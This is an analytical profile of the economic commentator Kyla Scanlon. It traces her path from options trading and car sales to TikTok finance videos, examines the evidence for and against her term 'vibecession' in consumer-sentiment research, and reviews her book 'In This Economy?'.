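# Kyla Scanlon: her career from TikTok finance videos to economics commentary and authorship

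## Education, first jobs and the move to short economics videos

Kyla Scanlon is an American economic commentator who explains markets, prices and government policy in short online videos and a newsletter. In June 2022 she coined the word "vibecession" for a period when people feel bad about the economy although the data are fairly good. She published an introductory book, *In This Economy?*, in 2024. According to her current biography at the American Institute for Boys and Men, where she is a fellow, more than one million people follow her across TikTok, Instagram, Substack and YouTube.

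### Options, university and a summer of car sales

Scanlon grew up near Louisville, Kentucky. At 16 she got a children's account at the broker E*Trade and her father taught her to trade options, according to *Gen Z’s favorite economist is 27-year-old TikTok star Kyla Scanlon* (Adamczyk and Abrams, 2024). In other versions of the story, he opened the account and she taught herself. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a set date. Scanlon treated the trading as a summer job and was "really bad at it", as she told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Kyla Scanlon on Communicating Economic Ideas through Social Media* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024). She used a trade called an iron condor, a set of four options that earns a small, capped profit if a price stays within a range and makes a capped loss if it does not. When Cowen asked how she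 had lost so much on a Brazilian fund, she said she had tried to avoid nearly all risk, so she could earn little but could still lose money.

Scanlon told Cowen that her blog, "Scanlon on Stocks", grew out of the summer of trading. In SUCCESS's *Understanding Our Economy* (2024), she placed it in her college years, which fits most other accounts. According to Miao's Wall Street Journal profile, *The 27-Year-Old Economic Adviser for Gen Z* (2024), her father read the blog avidly and was at times its only reader.

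Scanlon went to Western Kentucky University because the Ivy League cost too much and Western gave her a full scholarship. She arrived intending to study engineering, considered medicine, and changed her plans after an economics class. In 2019 she graduated as valedictorian with three majors: financial management, economics and business data analytics. While there, she worked as a research assistant and tutor and founded a Women in Economics Club with Cathy Carey, one of her professors, according to the University of Southern Indiana's *People are the economy*.

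In the summer of 2017, Scanlon took an internship at a Louisville dealership, where she sold 38 Hyundais by her count. She now treats the job as formative. Customers arrived over budget, and some did not understand a down payment or an interest rate. "People don't even know what an interest rate is," she remembers thinking. On a five-year loan of $20,000, a buyer pays about $2,600 in interest at 5% and about $5,500 at 10%. Cowen suggested that her video career began at the dealership, and she agreed, but added that she had realized how much the job mattered only a few months earlier, while talking about it. Her account therefore involves some hindsight, but she did write a piece on the economics of car sales in her first years out of college, well before she had an audience.

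### Capital Group, On Deck and Bread

Scanlon wanted a doctorate, but her professors advised her to work at a large institution first. Capital Group, an investment management firm, hired her in Los Angeles. She got in through a "blind résumé", which hides details such as the applicant's university, and she doubts that a big firm would otherwise have considered a Western Kentucky graduate.

Accounts of the next two years differ. According to Miao, Scanlon left Capital Group after less than two years to build a finance curriculum at On Deck, a San Francisco startup then creating an online education and networking platform, and left On Deck in the autumn of 2021 to make videos full-time. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' speaker biography, *Kyla Scanlon*, gives the same order, from Capital Group to an education startup's investment arm to her own company, but doesn't name On Deck. In ThinkAdvisor's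 *Social Media Star Kyla Scanlon Is Making Finance Fun* (2021), however, she leaves Capital Group after a year and nine months and goes straight to building her own platform. Her 2024 account to SUCCESS also omits On Deck, and the short biography from her publisher, Penguin Random House's *Kyla Scanlon*, ends at Capital Group.

The earliest evidence on dates is the best. In July 2021 she said that she had "left asset management back in February, started in tech" and then made more TikToks, according to Benzinga's *Who Is Kyla Scanlon And How Did She Become So Popular?* (2021). Counting back a year and nine months from February 2021 gives May 2019, when she finished her degree, so the figures agree. The shorter versions seem to leave out a job rather than contradict the longer ones. It is safe to say that she was at Capital Group from 2019 to February 2021 and at On Deck for part of 2021,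 and that she worked for herself from that autumn. She has also given different reasons for leaving asset management. In 2021 she called Capital Group "a great company" where she could not build anything of her own; by 2024 she was saying that "making rich people richer" was not her calling.

Bread, her financial education company, is harder to date. In July 2021, probably while still at On Deck, she was already describing a platform with financial education behind it, and that November she described a "financial playground". The name was in use by September 2022. Around then she told the podcast Compounding Curiosity that she wanted to make a finance version of the language-learning app Duolingo and to help financial advisory firms reach younger clients. At that point she had a large file of terms, definitions and drawings. A later speaker biography, *Kyla Scanlon*, still lists her as chief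 executive of Bread, while the American Institute for Boys and Men lists her as founder of Kyla Labs and doesn't mention Bread. Her own descriptions of Bread are all of plans, and her work reached the public through the videos and the newsletter instead.

### How the audience grew

Scanlon started her newsletter before her videos. Capital Group's compliance rules barred her from writing about markets, so she wrote about other subjects under other titles, one of them a play on "math musings". She used statistical software to analyze her own data from the dating app Hinge, applied game theory to Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, and compared the costs and benefits of driving with those of walking or cycling. She therefore started the newsletter before February 2021, though the exact date is uncertain. It had become Kyla's Newsletter, on the publishing platform Substack, by the Compounding Curiosity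 interview in late 2022.

Market Realist (2023) dates Scanlon's first TikToks to December 2020, but she has said she started in March 2021. In Marketplace's *For TikTok maker Kyla Scanlon, it’s about making finance fun* (2022), she tied the start to the GameStop episode, "a year and a half ago". Her date is better supported, although she may have posted a few clips earlier. She was living alone in a 350-square-foot apartment during the pandemic, and talking to a screen was a way to reach people.

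Early in 2021, small investors, many of them organising on the Reddit forum WallStreetBets, drove the share price of GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, far above what its earnings could justify. Miao reports that a post by Scanlon about the frenzy became popular. When Scanlon listed her early hits that July, she started with a video on Archegos Capital, an investment firm that had collapsed in March, followed by one on Elon Musk. The Musk video, from May, drew almost 10,000 likes on Twitter.

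Arena Magazine's *Gen-Z's Capitalist Whisperer* describes a 2021 video in which Scanlon argued that WallStreetBets traders wanted company in a lonely year more than they wanted money. That November, she told ThinkAdvisor that memes drove the market and that a focus on fundamentals, meaning a company's earnings and assets, "just doesn't make sense anymore". That claim looked weaker by the spring of 2022, when meme stocks were falling. In the *Transcript* of an episode of Odd Lots, Bloomberg's markets podcast, she said more cautiously that the price of such a stock rests on collective belief and drops when that belief goes. Asked whether buying GameStop had been a political act, she said some buyers thought so but called it "mostly a money grab". Her other predictions from November 2021 had mixed results. She expected a market correction, and 2022 was the worst year for US stocks since 2008.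 She also thought part of the inflation was transitory, but inflation went on to reach a four-decade high.

Making videos went from a hobby to a job for Scanlon in the autumn of 2021, when Bankless, a crypto media company, agreed to pay her for them. According to Miao, she then quit On Deck. Scanlon has described the same move as a leap with "no safety net" and not much of a plan. The two accounts can both be true, since a single sponsor in a volatile industry offers little security.

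| Date | Audience | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 98,100 on TikTok; 67,400 on Twitter | ThinkAdvisor |
| September 2022 | nearly 150,000 on TikTok | Marketplace |
| November 2023 | 423,000 across Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube; 51,000 newsletter subscribers | University of Southern Indiana |
| June 2024 | nearly 180,000 on TikTok; 42,000 on YouTube | Adamczyk and Abrams |
| Late 2024 | about 200,000 each on TikTok, Instagram and X | Arena Magazine |
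| 2026 | over one million across TikTok, Instagram, Substack and YouTube | American Institute for Boys and Men |

Scanlon became known through TikTok, but most of her later audience growth came on other platforms. She added about 50,000 TikTok followers in the ten months to September 2022 and about 30,000 in the next 21 months. The combined totals count people once for each platform where they follow her.

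### The Federal Reserve in forty seconds

Scanlon's recurring character was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank. The Fed sets short-term interest rates and has twelve regional banks, each with its own president. Congress has given it two goals, stable prices and high employment, which can conflict. When the Fed raises rates, loans cost more, so households and firms borrow and spend less. That slows the rise in prices but can also put people out of work.

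In August 2022, with inflation high, Fed chair Jerome Powell spoke for less than nine minutes at the Kansas City Fed's annual retreat in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Scanlon made a video version lasting about 40 seconds, which she discussed soon afterwards with the Marketplace host Kai Ryssdal. She plays Powell herself, with glasses pulled down her nose. She first reduced the speech to a single claim, that the Fed will keep raising rates until prices are stable and accepts some economic pain on the way. She then used Powell's name to express it. "Pow" becomes the blow that the economy is about to take, and his first name becomes a verb, as in "Jerome-ing these rates upwards". She also included a line about the speech's brevity, which she took to mean that he had one point and wanted nobody to miss it. She made the cuts abrupt on purpose, telling Ryssdal that a chaotic video helps to convey that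 the economy might get chaotic.

This is an accurate summary of what Powell said but a less complete explanation. The lines that Marketplace broadcast include the decision and its downside, but not why more expensive loans slow inflation. Other videos explained more. Her most-viewed TikTok as of late 2024, with over 700,000 views, was about a 2021 tweet in which the hedge fund manager Michael Burry speculated that the United States was heading for hyperinflation. Scanlon defined the term as price rises of more than 50% a month, gave some history and said that the view was Burry's, not hers. The definition is the useful part because prices rising 50% a month multiply about 130 times in a year, whereas US inflation peaked in 2022 at roughly 9% a year.

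Scanlon's first TikTok took 12 hours to edit, and by September 2022 a video took her three to five hours from script to posting. She looked at the sound wave on her screen and cut out the gaps between words, which is why she seems never to breathe. Many viewers complained about the speed, and she replied that people got something from watching two or three times. Fast Company's *Kyla Scanlon Educator and founder* (2022) reports that she had made more than 400 posts by September 2022 and aimed to post at 7 p.m. Eastern time because TikTok's algorithm rewarded it. A member of a mutual fund forum objected to an "omg" in one of her essays and thought she should be ashamed of such an unacademic style. She replied that jargon does not get people to listen.

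### Who pays, and the FTX video

In 2024 Scanlon told Miao that she earned six figures a year, though her income varied widely from quarter to quarter. It came from speaking fees, advertising on her videos, paid newsletter subscriptions, consulting and other projects, and a book advance had helped a great deal. YouTube pays her well for each view because advertisers value a finance audience. Kyla's Newsletter is free to read, but on an undated copy of its *About* page she asks willing readers for $10 a month or $110 a year, in the spirit of buying her a coffee.

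Sponsorships are risky for someone who explains markets, because vouching for the wrong company can do her serious harm. Scanlon's early sponsors included the crypto firms Bankless and Ledger, as well as Bloomberg Opinion. She undercharged at first. Companies also tried to slip exclusivity clauses into contracts, so she took an online course in contract law and sent drafts back with the passages she did not understand marked in red.

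She also made a video for FTX, the crypto exchange that collapsed in a major fraud in November 2022. She has called it a "wake-up call" to be more particular about whom she works with. Miao gives neither a date nor a fee for the video, so it is hard to say how serious a lapse it was. Other finance creators also promoted FTX, and investors sued them for $1 billion, according to Fortune's *Finance YouTubers who promoted FTX have now been handed a $1billion lawsuit* (2023). In November 2021, Scanlon owned crypto herself and called it "a bullish bet on humanity".

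She describes changing which sponsors she accepts, not refusing them altogether. By 2024 she was interviewing business leaders and economists for Public, a digital brokerage, and had posted a paid TikTok about a measure of well-being from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Miao reports that she discloses paid partnerships. Those two clients are safer than an offshore crypto exchange, though a brokerage still has an interest in whether her viewers trade.

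### Economist, influencer, educator, commentator

Headline writers often call Scanlon an economist. Adamczyk and Abrams's article does so in its title but calls her a commentator in the text. She refuses the word because she has no doctorate, and when someone uses it, "I get emails," she told Luzarraga in *Kyla Scanlon*, a profile for the magazine Flaunt. Her refusal is prudent and also accurate, because she explains and interprets other people's data and research, while economists usually produce their own.

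She has resisted the label "influencer" less consistently. Her newsletter page has "not an influencer!" in brackets, and Miao's profile opens with her dislike of the term, which she explains by saying she isn't trying to sell her followers anything except perhaps a book. That reason is a little weak, since she takes sponsorship. She later told Luzarraga that the objection was "just me being a curmudgeon" and that she understood why people call her an influencer, even if she feels far removed from creators who go viral for dances.

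Scanlon has used the label "educator" longest, and it fits her purpose, since economics education is her goal and social media is "just the medium". The label "economic commentator" came from Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, whom Scanlon had interviewed in 2022. It suits work that follows the news and includes opinions, and it doesn't imply a credential. Daly is a slightly odd source for the label, since she belongs to the institution Scanlon comments on most.

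## The word "vibecession": what it meant and how it held up

Scanlon had been making videos for little more than a year when she coined "vibecession", the word that made her known beyond them. It combines "vibes", people's collective feelings about the economy, with "recession", a broad and lasting fall in economic activity. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research dates recessions, usually many months afterwards, by looking at jobs, income, spending and production. Two quarters of falling gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, is a popular rule of thumb but not the committee's test.

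Economists measure the vibes through consumer sentiment surveys, in which households regularly rate their finances and the economy. The University of Michigan runs the longest-standing one. Its index uses five questions, listed on the economics blog besttrousers. Households say whether they are better off than a year ago, whether they expect to be better off in a year, how they see the country's prospects over the next year and the next five years, and whether it is a good time to buy large household items. The index is set so that 1966 equals 100.

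### From a newsletter to the dictionary

Scanlon introduced the word on 30 June 2022 in *The Vibecession*, an issue of her newsletter. She defined it as "a period of temporary vibe decline" during which data such as trade and industrial activity are "relatively okayish". She also described it as the vibes of a recession but "maybe not the economic reality of one (yet)".

On 4 August the New York Times published her guest essay on the idea, and a book deal followed. The essay, reprinted in the Star Tribune as *The vibes in the economy are … weird* (2022), defines a vibecession as "a period of declining expectations" that people feel because of real-world worries and past experiences. This definition leaves out the condition that economic data are acceptable, so on its own it would also fit the months before an ordinary recession.

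By December 2023, when she published *It's More Than Just Vibes* (2023), Scanlon had shortened her definition of a vibecession to a "disconnect between consumer sentiment and economic data", which is how most people now use the word. She had also dropped "temporary", which matters because the gap has now lasted more than four years. Dictionary.com had published the word the day before her piece appeared, and some writers date the coinage to about then. An economist at the asset manager AllianceBernstein wrote in *Is the “Vibe-cession” for US Consumers on Its Way Out?* (2024) that analysts had come up with it "over the past few months". Scanlon was already complaining that the discussion of vibes had "gotten lazy".

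Scanlon has never presented the underlying idea as new, and traces it to John Maynard Keynes's "animal spirits", among other sources. Keynes used the phrase in 1936 for the spontaneous urge to act that leads people, especially business investors, to go ahead when they cannot calculate the odds. Animal spirits help explain why people invest and can be high or low in any economy, whereas a vibecession is a particular situation in which the mood is worse than the economic figures. Scanlon's essay blurs this distinction a little by describing animal spirits as "flawed assumptions".

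### Could gloom cause a recession?

In the summer of 2022, Scanlon argued that the economic data were tolerable but people felt worse than the data warranted, and that enough gloom could bring on the recession they feared. Gloomy people spend less, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP.

The newsletter describes how this might work. Someone who lived through the 2008 recession and now sees home prices soaring expects things to keep getting worse, and so spends less. When enough people do this, the expectation comes true. Inflation can feed on itself similarly, because firms that expect higher prices raise their own, and workers who expect them ask for more pay.

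Her own figures suggest that "okayish" was a fair word for production and jobs but a generous one for what a paycheck could buy. Consumer prices had risen 9.1% in a year. Wages after inflation had fallen 3.1%, the equivalent of cutting a $50,000 salary by $1,550. Home prices were up 40% in two years, and about 15% of renters were behind on their payments. She could also point to a fairly strong labor market, easing shortages and falling shipping rates.

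The first estimates showed GDP shrinking in both of the first two quarters of 2022, which is why many people said a recession had already begun. In its September 2024 annual revision, the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised the second quarter's fall to a small rise. Hiring also helped Scanlon's case, as the Labor Department reported 528,000 new jobs for July the day after her essay appeared. The reprint mentions the strong report and lacks the phrase "with worsening data", which Fox News quoted from the original.

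There is good evidence that people felt worse than the usual data would predict, even accounting for high inflation. Besttrousers estimated how sentiment had moved with unemployment, inflation and interest rates before the pandemic, then used that relationship to predict later readings. When Scanlon coined "vibecession", actual sentiment was just over 20 points below the prediction. In January 2024, with unemployment at 3.7% and inflation down to 3.1%, the model predicted about 100 and the sentiment index stood at 79.

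The weakest step in the vibecession argument is from gloom to lower spending. Scanlon noted in June 2022 that people were still spending, although they were pulling back on things like air travel because of the cost. They kept spending, and according to UBS, private consumption in the last quarter of 2023 was 10% higher than four years earlier, while consumer confidence was 20% lower. The working paper *Sentiment Shocks* does find that changes in sentiment account for around 35% of the fluctuations in spending on durable goods within a year. But households had unusual protection in 2022. In Ma's *Bad ‘vibes’ may be having a bigger impact on the economy now* (2025), NerdWallet economist Elizabeth Renter mentions excess savings, pauses on debt payments and the ease of finding a better job. She thought those protections had mostly gone by 2025, so bad vibes could do more damage.

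Consumer spending does make up roughly 70% of GDP, so if gloom had cut it by 2%, GDP would have dropped by about 1.4% before any knock-on effects. But the 70% figure isn't enough to support the argument, because it doesn't show how much people cut back when they feel gloomy. Scanlon wrote that sentiment "largely" drives spending, but income and savings also matter a great deal, and both held up better than sentiment did.

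Scanlon's description of the mood has held up much better than her theory of its effects. She wrote that expectations "could very well" lead to a recession, but the committee never declared one for 2022. This doesn't refute her, since she said only that it could happen, but it does count against the mechanism she proposed. Inflation also came down without a recession even though the Fed kept raising rates. Scanlon had argued that demand was already slowing and that the economy needed more workers and goods instead of higher rates.

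### The study behind the 42% figure

Scanlon supported her claim that vibes "drive what people do" with a study in which media narratives accounted for 42% of the fall in consumer sentiment in the second half of 2021. The study, *Narrative-Driven Fluctuations in Sentiment* (Macaulay and Song, 2022), is a working paper dated the day before her newsletter post.

The two economists gathered 3,327 articles on inflation from 28 news outlets and used software to sort the content into two narratives. The first connected inflation to wages, costs and consumers, and the second mostly to central banks and bonds. They then compared the tone of Twitter users' posts in the 24 hours before and after they shared an article. When inflation was high, people's posts became gloomier after they shared articles of the first kind. In 2021 the media shifted towards that narrative.

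To estimate the effect on the wider economy, Macaulay and Song multiplied these effects by how common each narrative was. The Michigan index fell 19% between June and December 2021, and they attributed 8 percentage points of that, or about 42% of the fall, to the media's shift. They called this estimate a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warned that the inflation results were not causal, since people who share a gloomy article may have been getting gloomier anyway.

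Scanlon reported the number accurately. The paper's abstract gave it without those warnings, so the overstatement was partly the authors'. But the study measured what people wrote, so it doesn't show that gloom changes their spending, which is where her argument most needed support. The authors later became more careful. The abstract of the Bank of Canada version (2023) omits the 42%, and *News Media, Inflation, and Sentiment* (2023) concludes only that media narratives "may" have contributed to the decline.

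Later evidence also makes it less likely that the media played a large role. In *Here's a model of consumer sentiment that doesn't suck*, the data journalist G. Elliott Morris found that the tone of economic news explained about 14% of the variation in how many people blamed high prices for their worse finances. In his October 2025 poll of 1,567 people, 41% of those who followed political news least named prices or inflation as the country's biggest problem, compared with 25% of those who followed it most. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the news were making people gloomy about prices.

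### Were people simply poorer?

Critics immediately objected that the mood was no mystery. Fox News reported that Twitter users were attacking the essay. One of them, Stephen Miller, a contributing editor at The Spectator, summed it up as "Your bad vibes are to blame for this recession, man." Others replied to him by describing how much inflation had raised their grocery bills.

This reading is unfair to what Scanlon wrote. In the newsletter she said that pointing to the data "doesn't recognize the everyday experience of many", and she discussed rents, gas and food. The essay mentions falling real wages and the cost of housing. Still, she invited the reading by placing "the root of economic problems" in expectations when many people's pay was buying less.

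However, hardship alone doesn't explain the gap. Besttrousers split the Michigan survey into three income groups and found that sentiment among the poorest third was closest to its predicted level. If poverty were behind the vibecession, the poorest households should have moved furthest from the prediction. Before 2020, the richest third scored about 17 points higher than the poorest, and the difference has since narrowed to 9.

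### Who says there is a vibecession now?

In January 2024 the mood seemed to be recovering, and the economist Arindrajit Dube joked that the "Great Vibecession" was looking transitory (Fortune, 2024). But in June Scanlon told Axios that "we are in one now more than ever" and that the election would make it worse (*Vibecession "now more than ever"*, 2024).

The positions reversed the following spring. Sentiment plunged as Donald Trump threatened tariffs, and Fortune (2025) wrote that the vibecession had come back or never left. Scanlon said in early April that it had not come back, because this time "the sentiment is warranted". She cited a weakening labor market, lingering inflation and forecasters' talk of recession, according to Botros's *Kyla Scanlon, the Gen Z economic commentator who coined the word ‘vibecession,’* (2025). Botros pointed out that the hard data were still fairly solid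 and that those forecasters thought a recession less likely than not.

Politicians also used the word. In March 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the administration was focused on the real economy, "not fake news polling or 'vibecessions'", in a post that the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker preserves. Late that year, in an interview quoted in Econbrowser's *SecTrsy Bessent*, he complained that the mainstream media had dismissed inflation under Joe Biden as a vibecession. He was criticizing others for dismissing bad sentiment with the word, as he had done himself in March. Scanlon's term is easy to use this way because it doesn't specify which data count.

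Around the start of 2026, Scanlon discussed the word's meaning with Scott Alexander, who had written a long post about the vibecession on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. She said the vibecession began in the summer of 2022, when sentiment and economic data diverged, and that the previous decade had no comparable malaise. She now saw it as partly a "meaning-making crisis", in which people had lost trust in institutions and in their own future stability. She also repeated that "we really aren't in one right now", because the data had worsened.

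Alexander replied in *Highlights From The Comments On Vibecession*, claiming "death of the author". He remembered people complaining about vanishing opportunities and a broken social contract well before 2022, and thought something like this was needed to explain the Trump and Sanders campaigns. He noted that GDP had just grown at a rate of 4.3%. He said Scanlon had "spiritual copyright" on the word, so he offered "The Great Vibepression" as a name for the longer problem.

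Scanlon has a stronger argument than Alexander about when the vibecession began. He is probably right that people complained in the 2010s, but sentiment then was about what economic conditions would predict. Her case that the vibecession had ended is weaker. In the spring of 2026, unemployment was 4.4% and annual inflation was 2.4%, and besttrousers put the gap between predicted and actual sentiment at around 40 points, almost twice its size when she coined the word. The economy had weakened, as she said, and employment fell by 92,000 in February. But sentiment had worsened much more, so the vibecession had grown by her own 2023 definition.

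In April the Michigan index fell to its lowest level on record, below its lows during the stagflation of the 1970s and after the 2008 crisis. The war with Iran had pushed gas above $4 a gallon, an obvious cause of some of the new gloom. But the economist Paul Krugman, who credits Scanlon with the word "vibecession", wrote in *Lies, Damned Lies and Economic Vibes* that the economy was "objectively not bad enough" to justify the worst sentiment in history.

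### Prices and memory

The most direct test of whether the gap is only vibes is *The way we were* (2026), by Jared Bernstein, a former economic adviser to Biden whom Scanlon has interviewed, and Daniel Posthumus. The paper predicts the Michigan index from inflation over the past year, unemployment, stock returns and growth in real consumer spending. They fitted the model to 1990–2019, where it works well, then used it to predict later years. From 2021–22, actual sentiment drops far below the prediction. The Conference Board's confidence index shows the same gap, though smaller.

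The model already includes inflation, so inflation can't explain the gap in any simple way. Bernstein and Posthumus suspected that people care about the level of prices as well as how fast they are rising. If grocery prices go up 20% and then stop rising, inflation returns to zero but groceries still cost 20% more. They first tried measuring inflation over four years instead of one. This kept the predicted mood low for longer but got its direction wrong, since sentiment improved in 2023–24 while their measure worsened.

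They then extended the 2014–19 price trend to the present, as a stand-in for what people had come to expect, and added a "price-spike" term:

price spike = log(actual price level) − log(price level on the old trend)

Suppose people were used to 2% inflation and prices rose 20% in five years. At the old rate, prices would have risen about 10%, so the price spike is roughly 8%. Adding this term to the model closes the gap completely, and in 2024–25 people were even a little more cheerful than predicted.

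This confirms Scanlon's observation, including her date, but changes its meaning. If the price level counts as economic data, there was hardly any disconnect between the data and public sentiment, and people were reacting to a number that the standard models had left out. That explanation fits her newsletter, which discusses rent and gas, better than her essay, which attributes the gap between data and experience to "noise" and animal spirits.

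Krugman was not fully convinced. He argued that many things changed with Covid, so a variable that jumped at the same time may only be a sign that something happened. He also thought the effect should have worn off, since few people remember what groceries cost in 2021. And prices rose by almost the same amount in Ronald Reagan's first term as under Biden, yet Reagan won reelection on "Morning in America". Krugman tentatively explained the latest fall by saying that voters had believed Trump's promise to lower prices and now knew he had misled them.

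Bernstein replied in *Talking Vibes With Jared Bernstein* (2026) that the shocks had kept coming. Tariffs and then the Iran war raised prices again before people could get used to the last increase. He said the Reagan era was different because Americans in 1980 had lived with high inflation for years, whereas those in 2021 had lived with low inflation for decades. His paper with Posthumus gives this some support. A model fitted to 1959–79 shows no vibes gap in the inflation that followed, and adding a price spike makes the model slightly worse. The explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing that the price effect was missing from the earlier period.

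Morris's work better answers the worry about coincidence. He divided excess prices by the average inflation of the previous ten years, so the same jump counts for more after a decade of low inflation. He fitted the model only to data up to 2016, so the pandemic could not influence it. Its typical error after 2020 was 8.7 points, compared with 21.4 without the price term. The model did about as well on the 1970s. Prices probably explain most of the original vibecession. They explain the fall since 2025 less well, and Bernstein himself says they are "not the only thing".

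Part of the recent gap may also come from how the Michigan survey is conducted. It has moved to online interviews, which produce gloomier answers. Bernstein notes in *Good Macro, Bad Micro* that Michigan's index shows the largest gap of the main measures. He still finds a real gap, since sentiment in Morning Consult's separate daily survey was 23% below its pre-pandemic peak in June 2026.

The latest Michigan consumer sentiment reading, preliminary for December 2026, is 55.7, up from 51.5 in November, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026). Unemployment was 4.0% in November (CFi.CN, 2026). The improvement in sentiment came from expectations, while people's view of their current finances slipped again because of the cost of living. Econbrowser's *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026) shows that after November's elections, expectations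 among Democrats and independents moved in the opposite direction from those among Republicans. Sentiment remains low even after an adjustment for the change in survey method.

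## The book "In This Economy?"

Scanlon's New York Times essay on the vibecession drew critics, but it also attracted a publisher. Penguin Random House asked her whether she had ever thought of writing a book, she told the host Barry Ritholtz in Masters in Business' *Kyla Scanlon on Vibecessions & Gen Z* (2024). She had thought about it since she was eight, when she wrote a book about a penguin.

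At the time she was planning a financial education startup, probably Bread, and had taken the idea to the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy. She decided she could not build a company and write a book at once, and chose the book, which would explain why she only ever described Bread as a plan. O'Shaughnessy's firm, O'Shaughnessy Ventures, supported her for a year as its first entrepreneur in residence.

Miao reports that Scanlon turned in a 300-page draft within a few months. Crown Currency, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published *In This Economy? How Money & Markets Really Work* on 28 May 2024, nearly 22 months after the essay. Morgan Housel, who wrote *The Psychology of Money*, contributed a foreword, and Scanlon drew the 60 illustrations herself. She told SUCCESS that good introductions to economics already existed, but the one she named, Hazlitt's *Economics in One Lesson*, was published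 in 1946. She wanted to give readers a "toolbox" for understanding the news.

### From castles to crypto

Scanlon starts with a drawing of an "Economic Kingdom", according to SuperSummary's study guide to *In This Economy?*. The castles stand for the Fed, inflation, the labor market, housing, stocks and bonds, commodities and the dollar. The Fed's cannons represent tools such as interest rates, and they rarely hit their target directly because so many other things get in the way. Scanlon told Ritholtz that people get stuck on how the parts of the economy affect each other, and the drawing suits that problem well. It also shows that the Fed's control is imprecise, which her 40-second Powell video left out.

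She then covers money, from Mesopotamian clay tokens to modern currencies that rest on government backing and public trust. Next she discusses banking, including the 2008 crisis and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, and then the dollar's role in world trade. She introduces supply and demand with her grandmother's banana bread before turning to larger examples such as used cars, whose prices rose 40% between mid-2019 and early 2022.

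The book next covers inflation, labor, housing, stocks, bonds and crypto, including the collapse of FTX, before explaining government budgets and the Fed in detail. In one metaphor, Scanlon describes the labor market as a mountain goat climbing steadily while the Fed pulls on a rope to slow it down. The last part surveys economic theories, sets out what she thinks is wrong with the American economy and ends with proposals on healthcare, immigration, housing, education and clean energy.

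### Gingerbread yetis and real GDP

Scanlon explains GDP with an invented country, the Gingerbread Yeti economy. She estimates its GDP, then divides by one plus that year's inflation rate to remove the effect of rising prices. A New Zealand economist criticizes the example in *Book review* (Sex, Drugs and Economics, 2025).

A simple example shows what works and what goes wrong. Suppose the country produces only gingerbread yetis, and bakes 100 of them every year. They cost $1 each in the first year, and the price rises 10% a year.

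| Year | Yetis baked | GDP at current prices | Divided by one year's inflation | In first-year prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $100 | – | $100 |
| 2 | 100 | $110 | $100 | $100 |
| 3 | 100 | $121 | $110 | $100 |

In the second year her method gives the right answer. GDP seems to have grown 10%, but dividing $110 by 1.10 shows that the country baked no more than before. In the third year, dividing $121 by 1.10 gives $110, which is the value in second-year prices. Set beside the first year's $100, it looks like growth that never happened. To compare the third year with the first, one has to divide by both years' inflation:

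real GDP = $121 ÷ (1.10 × 1.10) = $100

The simplification gets across the most important idea, that a country's GDP can rise without the country producing more, and a beginner can check this by counting yetis. But it leaves out the base year, the fixed year whose prices make the figures comparable. Scanlon also calls her result "real nominal GDP", which is a contradiction because nominal figures aren't adjusted for inflation. A reader who knows only this version could understand a headline about one year's growth but would misjudge growth over a decade.

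Scanlon also criticizes GDP for measuring spending but not well-being. Her example is the displacement of residents from Edgehill, a Nashville neighborhood, which GDP does not record. Edgehill's population went from 86% Black in 2000 to 14% in 2020, a change she attributes partly to badly designed zoning.

### What the vibes do

In a passage quoted in Alumni Ventures' *AV Essential Reads*, Scanlon writes that vibes, "our collective feelings about the economy", affect how much people borrow, spend, save and earn, as well as wages and the costs of food, gas and housing. The book therefore treats vibes as a cause of economic events as well as a reaction to them.

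She explains this with an "Uncertainty Cake", whose three layers are expectations, theory and reality. A tenant might expect a raise to cover the rent, while economists predict that lower inflation will cheer people up, and then the rent rises by more than the raise. Scanlon argues that when the layers don't match, people feel worse and spend less. The step from feeling worse to spending less is weak, as it was in her 2022 newsletter.

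Eggs are a better example. In late 2022, after bird flu had killed nearly 60 million birds, eggs became scarce and expensive. Alarming coverage then encouraged panic buying, which pushed prices up further. The claim that vibes made an existing shortage worse is modest and believable. Elsewhere Scanlon goes much further, writing that inflation is "entirely dependent on what people expect to happen!", a line a reader quoted on NetGalley, a site that gives reviewers early copies. Her inflation chapters contradict this. In them she lists company price rises, pressure in the labor market, disrupted trade and Europe's energy crisis as causes, and cites a New York Fed estimate that supply bottlenecks added three percentage points to inflation.

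Scanlon is also ambivalent about whether bad vibes are justified. In *Why People Feel Rotten About The Economy*, an interview with Nathan J. Robinson for Current Affairs, she said the point of the book is that people "feel bad for good reasons", such as the cost of housing, healthcare and child care. But in the book she also blames the gap between mood and data on negative news and a poor economic vocabulary. The difference matters because cheaper housing would fix the first problem, while better explanations would fix the second. She told Robinson that 70% of people felt fine about their own finances, but only 30% felt fine about the economy at large. By those figures, personal hardship can't fully explain the pessimism, so she is probably right to keep both explanations, but she doesn't say how much each matters.

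### "People are the economy"

Scanlon's main claim, which Ritholtz read back to her, is "people are the economy, so let's make the economy about the people." Marketplace's *Kyla Scanlon wants to remind us that “people are the economy”* (2024) reprints the book's introduction, where she illustrates the first half of this claim with a cup of coffee. The customer's money goes to the shop, which spends it on beans, wages and rent, and every step is somebody's decision.

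The second half doesn't follow from the first. An army consists of soldiers, but that alone is no reason to run it for their benefit. Most readers will accept the value judgment anyway. It means judging policies by how people live as well as by growth, and it supports her complaint that no minimum-wage worker in the United States can afford a two-bedroom apartment. She calculates that the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour would be about $24 if it had kept up with productivity since 1968. Her figure uses average productivity, which may have grown faster than productivity in low-paid jobs.

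The claim leaves open whose interests should come first when people's interests conflict. According to Scanlon, a home costs 4.5 times the median family income, compared with 3 to 3.5 times in the past. To get back to 3.5, home prices would have to fall by about 22%, or incomes would have to rise by about 29% while prices stayed the same. Either change would help buyers, but owners would see their main asset fall in value or stagnate. Scanlon told Ritholtz that building more homes doesn't necessarily lower all home values. That may be true in many places, but homes can't become much more affordable unless some owners' houses lose value relative to incomes.

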